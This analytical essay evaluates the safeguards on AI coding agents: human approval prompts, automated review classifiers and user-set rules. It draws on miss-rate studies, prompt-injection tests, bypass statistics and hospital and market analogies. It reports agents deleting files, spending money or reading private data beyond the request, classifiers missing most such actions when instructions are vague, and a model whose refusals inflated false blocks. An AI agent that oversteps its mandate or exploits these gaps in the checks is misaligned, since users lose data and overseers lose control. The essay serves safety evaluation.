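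The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while automated review stopped 937 (89%). Automated review stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped six that automated review allowed. The other numbers in this table follow from these by subtraction.

| | Automated review stopped it | Automated review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
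| Person allowed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than automated review alone. If the two checks' misses had been unrelated, people would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that automated review allowed. They stopped only six, so those commands were probably harder for people to recognise too.

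The testers answered every prompt, including dozens of routine ones, so people could still be useful as a second check despite the results in the table. Someone who sees only three prompts a day, each for an action that is hard to undo, might do much better. But people might become less careful if they know that software is checking the same actions.

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while automated review stopped a steady share. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless the command's timing was random, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose the timing.

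The artificial setting could have affected the result in either direction. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and may not have known which files mattered. But people who know they are being evaluated may pay more attention than usual. The testers' expertise is also unclear. Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, but the caption of its chart, reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog (2026), calls them developers. A developer should be better at recognising a dangerous command.

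Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, as it did with Apollo's retest. It also reports that business customers who use automated review complete about 25% more code changes. It doesn't say who chose the commands. If they came from categories that the classifier was built to block, 89% would overstate its performance. The study tested only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often either check blocks safe ones. Still, these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of the large gap between 13.6% and 89%. Willison, a software developer, accepts that automated review is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still allowed 11% of the commands.

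Another of Anthropic's tests shows why it helps to include a group with no check. Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test whether malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads could make it do harm. With automated review on, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. Without any check, only about two in 2,160 attempts (0.09%) succeeded. The models resisted nearly every attack by themselves, so the test could hardly show whether automated review helped.

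Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with Codex's automated review and sandbox, which together prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Comparing only the results with review would have made Anthropic's check look far more effective than OpenAI's, even though most of the difference came from the models.

### Letting people set rules in advance

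People who tire of prompts could instead set rules once and let software apply them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned task, and the other seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

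One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For another 44 people, a model had already judged the actions, allowing eight and sending the other ten to the participant. The remaining 35 people chose a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

Per-action approval, in which people judged every action, blocked 59.6% of actions that went beyond the request. Automated review blocked 53.9%, and standing rules blocked 39.6%. After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval (interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the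 standing-rules group later, without random assignment, but both differences were slightly larger among the people originally assigned randomly.

The rules did little because people mostly avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, even though "never" would have blocked both of the assistant's attempts to read private information without blocking anything they had requested. Across the group, the assistant proposed 245 actions beyond the request. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. People were asked about the other 199 and approved 133.

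That is an approval rate of 67%, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action. We can't tell from Yan's study why the rates differed, though people may have felt that setting rules had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so asking users how safe they feel would not have revealed the weakness.

The 53.9% for automated review reflects the participants' decisions more than the model's. The model sent all seven excessive actions to people for approval, and they approved 46% of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven, but also three of the eleven requested actions, including the ride to the airport. Involving a person preserved those useful actions but lost nearly half the protection.

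Going beyond a request isn't always harmful. Of the 34 people who judged every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that action raises the group's blocking rate from 60% to 68%. A study of serious harm would need to use actions that nearly everyone who understood them would block.

### Showing people what an action would do

An approval prompt can omit the fact that makes an action harmful. For example, sending a file to an approved accountant looks harmless unless the prompt mentions that the file contains data the user wanted to keep private. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged six harmless actions and six dangerous ones.

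| What the prompt showed | Dangerous actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

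Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The study mainly compared the prompts in the last two rows, which contain the same facts and differ only in how they present them. After adjustment, organising the facts around the consequence reduced dangerous approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the new layout may help a lot, a little or not at all. When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved seven of the 30 actions in each group with either layout.

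Better prompts can also lead people to refuse more harmless actions, which is easy to overlook because the study used equal numbers of safe and dangerous actions. Suppose only 20 of every 1,000 prompts are for dangerous actions and people behave as they did in the study. Switching from the short description to the consequence prompt would stop about 15 dangerous actions instead of nine, but people would also refuse about 139 harmless actions instead of 82 and spend nearly five more hours answering. In practice, they would probably start to skim the prompts.

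### Why people stopped 14% in one study and 60% in another

Yan's participants stopped 59.6% of the excessive actions when they judged each one, more than four times the share Anthropic's testers stopped. Tiredness explains little of this gap, because Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% even early in a session.

The frequency of dangerous actions is a more likely cause. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous action per session, sometimes after more than 50 routine prompts. In Yan's study, seven of 18 prompts were for something the user hadn't requested, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. The study by Hossain and colleagues also supports this explanation. Half of its actions were dangerous, and people stopped 45% of the dangerous ones even when the prompt gave only a short description.

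But people don't always catch more excessive requests when those requests are more frequent. Automated review in Yan's study removed many of the harmless prompts, which raised the share of excessive requests from 39% to 70%. People blocked 53.9% of the excessive requests with the review and 59.6% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Perhaps frequency matters mainly when danger is so rare that people stop expecting it.

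The evidence on clarity is more direct, because Hossain and colleagues kept the frequency fixed. People stopped 45% of dangerous actions with less informative prompts and 76% with more informative ones. Yan's prompts were in plain language, such as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", while Anthropic's testers had to work out what a command would do. Unclear prompts also cause trouble outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and links 31 of them to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. Such reports can't show how often this happens.

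The two studies also gave participants different tasks. Yan told people that their role was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant". Anthropic's testers were there for a coding study, and the approval prompts interrupted their work. Most developers see these prompts while doing other work, so Anthropic's result is probably closer to how busy engineers respond.

An experiment could test separately how the frequency of dangerous actions and the clarity of prompts affect people's responses by randomly assigning people to four groups. Each group would see dangerous actions in either one in 50 prompts or one in three, with the prompts showing either the raw command or a plain statement of its effect. Everyone would do the same coding task and answer the same number of prompts, and researchers would score only the response to the last prompt, which would involve a dangerous action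 in every group, so tiredness would affect all groups equally. About 360 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 22%.

Suppose that when dangerous actions were rare, people stopped 15% of them if the prompts were unclear and 20% if they were clear. Suppose that when dangerous actions were frequent, people stopped 45% with unclear prompts and 60% with clear ones. Rewriting the prompts would then achieve little while danger remained rare. Companies would do better to remove most of the harmless prompts, so that dangerous actions made up a larger share of those people saw.

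### Approval fatigue in everyday work

Approval fatigue means that people check less carefully as they answer more requests. The best field evidence comes from a related task, reviewing agent-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 such reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

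Another explanation is that reviewers learned, correctly, that the agents' code needed fewer changes. Approving more code is a problem only if more faults get through. Researchers could test whether they do by planting faults in some of the code, or by checking whether code approved by experienced reviewers needed more repairs later.

Developers who review code carefully may still approve an AI agent's actions with little scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others. Heavy users may be more likely both to hear about incidents and to click through prompts, so the survey doesn't show that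 awareness makes people careless. But it gives companies reason to doubt that telling staff about past incidents will be enough to make them check actions carefully.

If approval prompts tire people enough, asking about more actions can make them less safe. In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. If a company asks its engineers about all 1,000, they get so tired of prompts that they stop only one dangerous action. If it asks about only the 50 riskiest, the engineers see eight of the dangerous actions, and if they stop 60% of those, they prevent about five. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) found the same pattern in a simulation, where safety rose and then fell as the number of requests increased. The simulation used 125 actions and language models in place of people, so it can't show how many prompts are too many.

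Well-timed prompts can also save work. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents that made mistakes. When agents asked for confirmation at chosen points during a task instead of only at the end, people finished 13.5% sooner, and 81% preferred this timing. They could correct an error before the agent built on it. The study measured time, not dangerous approvals, but it suggests that a trial should compare different prompt schedules, as well as comparing prompts with no prompts.

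### Why automated review has so many different miss rates

The results for automated review vary even more than those for people. Every figure in this table is for Claude Code, though the versions differ.

| Test | What counted as dangerous | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Sending private data to an outside destination | 5.7% |
| 1,053 planted commands | Commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous | 11% |
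| 52 real cases | Actions that staff refused at the time or that were flagged later | 17% |
| AmPermBench, November 2026 | Changes to something the user hadn't meant to include | 54% |
| AmPermBench, April 2026 | The same | 81% |

The 17% miss rate is valuable because it comes from real work, but it is imprecise. With about nine misses in 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that somebody noticed, so the true miss rate would be higher if the unnoticed ones were harder to recognise. Because staff had refused some of these actions themselves, the set can't show whether automated review does better than people.

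*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an April test of Claude Code on AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions. The 81% miss rate, with an interval of 74% to 87%, includes actions that never reached the classifier because Claude Code allows their type without review. The classifier missed 70% of the dangerous actions it did judge and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload.

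In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks on three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The miss rate was 54% for Claude Code, 93% for Codex and 80% for Alibaba's Qwen Code. Codex had done much better in OpenAI's own tests, where its reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of an agent doing too much and 99.3% of certain attacks that used hidden instructions.

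The fall from 81% to 54% doesn't show that Claude Code's review improved, because the agents proposed different actions each time and the November figure covers only actions that reached the check. The later figure is also based on just 24 dangerous actions. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 again, the classifier missed 10 one time and 16 another. Testers should therefore submit each action several times before comparing products.

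Most of these misses came from instructions that left out a rule. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include this limit. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 dangerous actions broke a rule that was not in the request or in anything else the agent had read.

Under Anthropic's own design, a vague request to clean up doesn't authorise a mass deletion. By that standard, the classifier should have blocked many of these actions, even though no stated rule prohibited them. It showed the same weakness in real cases, where most of the misses that Anthropic examined occurred because the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

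When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to each request, the miss rate on the same actions fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and between 20% and 26% for Codex. False-block rates also fell, to 2% or 3%, so the checks became more accurate, not just stricter. The rule also changed the agents' own behavior, and none proposed a forbidden action in 384 new runs that included it. However, the researchers took the rules from the answer key, and real users won't always think of the right one.

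Switching to a stronger model cut Claude Code's misses from ten in 24 to one, but raised false blocks from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 harmless actions. The stronger model had refused to answer every time the check reached its second stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so the miss rate alone made the stronger model look better than it was.

Automated review has no single miss rate. It might miss about 8% of dangerous actions at a company whose engineers give precise instructions, but more than half where the instructions are vague. Each company would have to test the check on requests like its own instead of relying on a figure such as the 7% from Apollo's retest. Anyone who publishes a miss rate should also report the false-block rate and describe the requests.

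### Why flagged sessions can mislead

All of these tests measure whether a check stops an action, not whether it reduces harm. Anthropic also looked for actual harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

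These percentages could arise if automated review prevents more than half of serious harm, but also if it prevents none. Suppose there are 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automated ones, with serious harm in 24 of each. The safety systems flag 381 of the manual sessions and 1,000 of the automated ones, perhaps because blocked commands look suspicious in the records. If the flagged sessions include all the harmful ones, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm is 24 in 381, or 6.3%, for manual sessions and 24 in 1,000, or 2.4%, for automated ones.

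Users also choose their own settings, and Anthropic recommends that they review actions themselves when changing important live systems. If they follow this advice, manual sessions will contain more of the work that could cause serious harm, which will make automated review look better than it is. But it could instead look worse, because agents work longer without stopping under automated review, so each session contains more actions that could go wrong.

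Counting harm in all sessions would remove the problem with flagging, but not the problem with users' choices. Removing that second problem requires randomly assigning users to checks.

### A randomised trial in real work

A trial could compare three action limits: approval prompts for every risky action, automated review, and automated review plus human approval for a short list of actions that can't be undone. In the third group, each prompt would state in plain words what the action would change. This combination is worth testing because Anthropic's experiment examined only people who had to answer every prompt.

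An outside body would randomly assign whole teams within each participating company, because colleagues share settings. The trial should last at least three months, so fatigue has time to develop. Every system in the trial would need working backups, and the outside body would end the trial early if one group was clearly suffering more harm.

The main outcome would be the share of developers who experience serious harm that they didn't request. Counting developers instead of sessions prevents longer sessions from distorting the result. The researchers would define serious harm in advance, for example as permanent loss of data, disclosure of private data or an outage of more than an hour. They would look for it in records of backup restorations, security logs and outage records, which exist whichever check a team uses. They would also read a random sample of sessions from each group, flagged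 or not, to find unnoticed harm.

At least two people would grade each possible case without knowing which check the team had. Someone would first have to remove approval prompts and block notices from the records, since either would reveal which check it was. Developers who changed their settings would still count in the group they were assigned to by lottery.

Suppose 3% of developers experience serious harm in three months with approval prompts, and automated review would halve that. The sample-size formula gives about 1,530 developers per group. With teams of eight and a correlation of 0.02 between teammates, this rises to about 1,750 per group, or 5,250 in total for the three groups. A company that sells a coding agent could recruit them from its customers.

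A trial of this size would be too small to show whether the person in the third group adds anything. Detecting a fall from 1.5% to 1% would take about 7,700 developers per group, even before adjusting for the grouping of developers into teams. The researchers could get some evidence on this from planted commands. Once a month, at a random time, each developer's agent would appear to propose a dangerous action that could not run. With 1,750 developers per group, that makes 5,250 planted actions per group over three months, enough to measure small differences in miss rates. Planting harmless actions that look alarming would let the researchers measure the false-block rate too.

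Developers would have to agree to planted commands beforehand, and knowing about them might make people more careful than usual. The trial would therefore probably overestimate how many dangerous actions people stop, though by much less than a study in which half the actions are dangerous.

The planted commands would also help explain the main result. If automated review stopped far more of them but teams suffered just as much harm, the planted commands might not resemble the actions that cause harm in practice, or the harm might come from actions that never reach the check. In the second case, improving the classifier would do little to reduce harm. If harm fell along with the miss rate, companies could put more trust in planted tests the next time they change the check, without repeating the whole trial.

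## Counting workarounds and the harm that limits cause

An action limit can stop most dangerous actions in a test and still do little good in practice. People may switch it off, run the blocked command themselves, or trust it too much and give their agents riskier work. The limit also sometimes blocks an action that somebody urgently needs. A count of blocked actions doesn't show whether any of these things happened.

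### How often people avoid the checks

Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. It also found that 62% of users had at some time bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions an agent uses to run programs and change files. Among command-line users, 49.5% had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

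Many of these rules were very broad. By Anthropic's count, 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind is nearly as permissive as the first, since a Python program can also delete files.

All of these figures describe approval prompts, because Anthropic made automated review the default only in August. Automated review seldom interrupts people, so they may have less reason to switch it off. It also ignores users' broadest rules while it is on, so more commands reach it. Anthropic designed it never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside address, but a user can still do this by leaving automated review or running the command by hand. The log then records a successful block, although the data has left the company. A tester could catch such cases by checking what happens in the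 ten minutes after each block.

### From a measured block rate to an effective one

Bypassing the check lowers the share of dangerous actions that reach it, which lowers the effective block rate in proportion. The table shows this for the rates from Anthropic's experiment with planted commands.

| Dangerous actions that happen with the check off | Approval prompts | Automated review |
|---|---|---|
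| None | 13.6% | 89% |
| 25% | 10.2% | 67% |
| 50% | 6.8% | 45% |

The middle row would be right for prompts if sessions with the checks off were as dangerous as the rest. They could be more dangerous, because people may switch off the checks for long jobs with many actions, or safer, because some users switch them off only inside a sandbox, where the agent can do little damage. A tester should record where each session ran and how many actions the agent took.

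The 62% can't be used in this calculation because it measures how common the habit is, not how many actions bypass the limits. It includes both people who clicked "don't ask again" once and people who never see a prompt.

Automated review would probably outperform prompts on commands like the planted ones, even if it were often bypassed. Its effective rate would fall to 10.2% only if nearly nine in ten dangerous actions happened while it was turned off.

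### More work and riskier work

Risk compensation means people take more risks because they feel protected. An engineer who trusts automated review might let an agent run overnight on a live database instead of a copy. The review may then stop the same share of dangerous actions as before, but more get through because there are more of them.

Doing more work has a similar effect on total harm. If automated review halved the harm per code change but customers made 25% more changes with it, as Anthropic reports, total harm would fall by 37.5% instead of 50%. This is a reason to report harm both per change and in total, but not a reason to avoid the review, since the extra changes are presumably useful.

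The lower a limit's miss rate, the more risk compensation it can withstand. People let through 86.4% of the planted commands and automated review let through 11%, so agents would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous actions under automated review before more got through than under human review. On vague instructions, where Yang and colleagues measured a miss rate of 54%, a 60% rise in attempts would be enough, assuming that people still missed 86.4%.

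To measure whether automated review leads engineers to take more risk, a randomised trial should count the dangerous actions that agents propose as well as those that the review stops. It should also record which systems each agent can reach at the start and end of the trial. If, after three months, teams with automated review have given their agents twice as many production passwords as the other teams have, their engineers are taking more risk.

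### A hospital trial of a near-absolute block

The randomised trial that comes closest to testing an action limit took place at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007. Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians kept prescribing the combination. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe what happened when their team had the hospitals' ordering software block these orders.

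The trial randomly assigned 985 clinicians to the new block and 986 to the pharmacists' calls. When the software blocked an order, the clinician saw a message saying that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could bypass the block by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a certain type of pneumonia. They used the second option only seven times.

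The university's ethics board was so sure the block would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to leave half the clinicians without it. It eventually approved the trial, with monthly checks for harm.

The researchers counted a success when the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians did not reorder after 111 of 194 blocked orders (57%), compared with 20 of the 148 orders in the control group that the software would have blocked (13.5%). They therefore repeated 43% of orders with the block and 86.5% without it, a fall of about half. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians with the block were "88% less likely" to reorder, but the 88% is a reduction in the odds, which is much larger than the reduction in the share when an event is this common. The block worked best in the first three months and then steadily less well, though the two groups still differed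 at the end.

The monthly checks found four patients whose treatment had suffered because of the block. One received the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two received warfarin one day and three days late. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The ethics board still considered the delays serious enough to end the trial after six months instead of the planned seven. According to Penn Medicine, the hospitals went back to having pharmacists call, and about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, in some cases for good reason.

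### Whether the block did more good than harm

We can't tell from the trial, because it measured orders and not bleeding. Even the orders are hard to interpret. HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations* reports that 78 of the 83 reorders by clinicians with the block were for warfarin. The on-screen message told clinicians who wanted warfarin to stop the antibiotic first, after which the order would go through. A clinician who did this within ten minutes would have counted as a failure, so the block may have prevented the combination in more than 57% of cases. But the 57% figure could also be too high, because a clinician who reordered after eleven minutes would have counted as a success.

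The 194 blocked orders involved only 52 patients, so the four delays affected about 8% of them (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 19%). The block raised the success rate by 44 percentage points. If it kept the same share of patients from getting both drugs, it spared about 23 of the 52. By this rough calculation, the block did more good than harm only if at least one in six of those 23 would otherwise have suffered something as bad as the delays. Strom and Schinnar say that weighing the benefit against the harm would require the medical records of patients who went on to receive both drugs.

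Less drastic alerts have a better record. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies. Almost all reported better prescribing, and most of those that tracked patient outcomes reported improvements. In one of the exceptions, wound infections rose after the introduction of an alert meant to shorten courses of antibiotics around heart surgery.

Just as the block made some doses late, a check on an AI agent might delay a security fix while attackers are already inside the system. A trial of action limits should count such delays as harm in every group, including the group without the limit. The Philadelphia researchers looked only for delays that the block had caused, so nobody knows how many patients in the control group also got a drug late.

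### Two nurses for every dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient gets them, which resembles an approval prompt. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) argues that hospitals should stop requiring these checks. Her team watched 298 nurses at an Australian children's hospital give 5,140 doses. For 3,563 of them, hospital policy required an independent double-check, in which neither nurse tells the other what to expect. The nurses did this for 36 doses, or 1%. For another 92.5%, a second nurse did check, but only after the first had shared details such as the name of the drug, so a report based on signatures would have shown high compliance.

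These checks had no detectable benefit. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without one, although the adjusted estimate is compatible with a modest effect in either direction. Where the second check was optional, doses that got one had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for doses that didn't. Perhaps nurses are good at judging when they need help, but the two sets of doses may also have differed in other ways. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

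Westbrook's team then tested truly independent checks in a simulation with planted errors. Single nurses caught 66% of the errors and pairs caught 78%. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, pairs would have caught about 89%. Part of the shortfall may come from social loafing, the tendency to make less effort on a shared task. Individual nurses were about 10% less likely to notice an error when working in a pair than alone. Only experienced nurses benefited from the second check. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, pairs caught 67% and single nurses 73%, a difference that could be due to chance.

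Engineers may similarly put less effort into reviewing an agent's actions when software also reviews them, so a company that wants both kinds of review should test them together.

Researchers can also learn from what happens when a safeguard is removed. Westbrook cites a children's intensive care unit in the United States that dropped compulsory double-checks for high-risk medicines and followed 4,417 children over 40 months. Errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements could have hidden a small increase in harm.

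Hospitals worldwide adopted double-checking without learning whether it protects patients. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found none that measured a change in harm. Adherence ranged from 52% to 97% of doses. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists the main reasons nurses skip the check, including interruptions, high workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. Westbrook points out that looking for a second nurse can also delay pain relief or antibiotics.

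### Trading halts and the rush before them

A limit can change behaviour before it blocks anything. Many stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which suspend trading after a large price movement so that investors can calm down. Investors who fear being unable to sell may hurry to sell before the halt, which pushes prices towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 1, 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day. Jian, Zhu and colleagues reconstruct what followed in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. On January 4, the first trading day, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed after the halt, and by 1:33 the index was down 7%. On January 7, the first halt came at 9:42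 a.m. and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule starting the next day.

Jian and colleagues looked for sudden price jumps in contracts based on the index. In the ten trading days before the rule, they found 13 jumps in 2,700 minutes (0.48%). While the rule was in force, they found 10 in 624 minutes (1.60%), excluding the time after each day's first halt.

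That comparison alone is weak, because the market had other reasons to fall. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from a research institute at Finland's central bank, notes that a six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders was about to expire. Jian and colleagues have better evidence from within the four days. Jumps became more likely as the index approached the threshold, but in a period without the rule, distance to the same level made no significant difference. They found no such effect on the direction of prices or on ordinary volatility.

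*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which volatility rises sharply as a halt approaches, and reports that market data support it. But earlier studies of trading limits reach conflicting conclusions about the magnet effect, as do studies of the four days China's circuit breaker was in force. A badly chosen threshold may also have contributed in China, where BOFIT reports that the rule would have stopped trading 20 times in the summer of 2015 alone, had it been in force.

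An action limit with a known threshold could cause a similar rush. For example, a company might freeze all deletions by agents for a day once they reach 50 in an hour. When the count gets to 45, engineers may hurry through deletions they would otherwise have checked. The company could test for this by showing the count to randomly chosen teams and hiding it from the others. If the teams that can see the count delete more than the others as it approaches 50, the limit is causing some of the risk it was meant to reduce.

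### Calculating the net benefit

A limit is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds the harm and cost it causes:

net benefit = P × H − B × c − D

Here *P* is the number of incidents the limit prevents, after subtracting any that risk compensation adds, and *H* is the average harm per incident. *B* is the number of harmless actions it blocks and *c* the usual cost of each such block. *D* is any further harm, such as an urgent action that comes too late. The limit breaks even when

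H = (B × c + D) / P

If automated review wrongly blocked harmless actions at the 0.4% rate Anthropic measured on its staff's actions, it would block 4,000 out of a million. If each block takes five minutes of an engineer's time, that adds up to about 333 hours. If the review also prevents ten incidents and causes no serious delays, it breaks even when each incident would have done harm equivalent to about 33 hours of work, or about $3,300 at an assumed $100 an hour.

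The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions. Except for the two false-block rates, the figures below are invented.

| What changes | Hours lost | Incidents prevented | Break-even harm per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 333 | 10 | 33 hours |
| A false block costs one minute | 67 | 10 | 7 hours |
| The review prevents only one incident | 333 | 1 | 333 hours |
| A quarter of harmless actions and half of dangerous ones bypass the review | 250 | 5 | 50 hours |
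| One false block in 1,000 delays something urgent, at a cost of 100 hours | 733 | 10 | 73 hours |
| The false-block rate is 8.5% | 7,083 | 11.3 | about 630 hours |

Five minutes is probably too high an estimate for most false blocks. Anthropic says that the agent usually has to retry only once, often without involving the user. But an average doesn't show the rare false block that does much more harm. If four of the 4,000 false blocks delay urgent actions until it is too late, the total cost in the fifth row more than doubles.

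The last row uses only the quick first filter in Anthropic's system. Its average of 630 hours per incident prevented understates how much time the extra caution takes. Compared with the full system, the filter alone prevents about 1.25 more incidents but takes 6,750 more hours, or roughly 5,400 hours for each additional incident prevented. That could be worthwhile for an agent that controls a power station, but is hard to justify for one that edits a website. The estimate is imprecise because it relies on only 52 dangerous actions.

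One of Anthropic's own cases suggests how much preventing an incident might save. During a long session, Claude queued deletions that would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of specialised processors, and automated review flagged the commands before they ran. If 300 processors had each lost two days of work at $3 an hour, the loss would have been about $43,000. Preventing that loss would more than cover the 4,000 false blocks, which cost about $33,000 at $100 an hour.

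The calculation so far compares automated review with no check at all, but the approval prompts it could replace also take time. In OpenAI's example, 7.2% of its coding agent's actions needed review, which would mean about 72,000 prompts per million actions. Answering them would take 320 hours at 16 seconds each, the median time for a short prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues. A company that replaces prompts with automated review might therefore lose almost no time overall, and would need to prevent very little additional harm for the change to be worthwhile.

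### Where the numbers should come from

Companies often know how many actions a limit blocked but not how many of the blocks were right. Gusto, which makes payroll software, found that about 10% of its sessions included at least one block by automated review. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the review is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But if the review wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block. Gusto's figure therefore doesn't show whether the review stopped many dangerous actions or none. Someone would have to read a random sample of the blocked actions to find out.

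The number of incidents prevented is the hardest figure to obtain, because it requires a comparison group. If a randomised trial estimates that a limit prevented ten incidents, with an interval of 2 to 18, the break-even harm in the basic example could be from 19 to 167 hours. A company whose typical incident causes 500 hours of harm can adopt the limit without a larger trial, but one whose typical incident causes 50 hours can't yet tell whether the limit is worthwhile.

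The result also depends on whose losses are counted. The engineer loses the five minutes, while customers bear much of the harm when the agent deletes their data. So an engineer may have good personal reasons to switch off a limit that is worth keeping for everyone else. A company could reduce this conflict by making false blocks quick to resolve and requiring a second person to agree before anyone switches off the check on live systems. That requirement is also an action limit, so the company should measure how often people get around it too.
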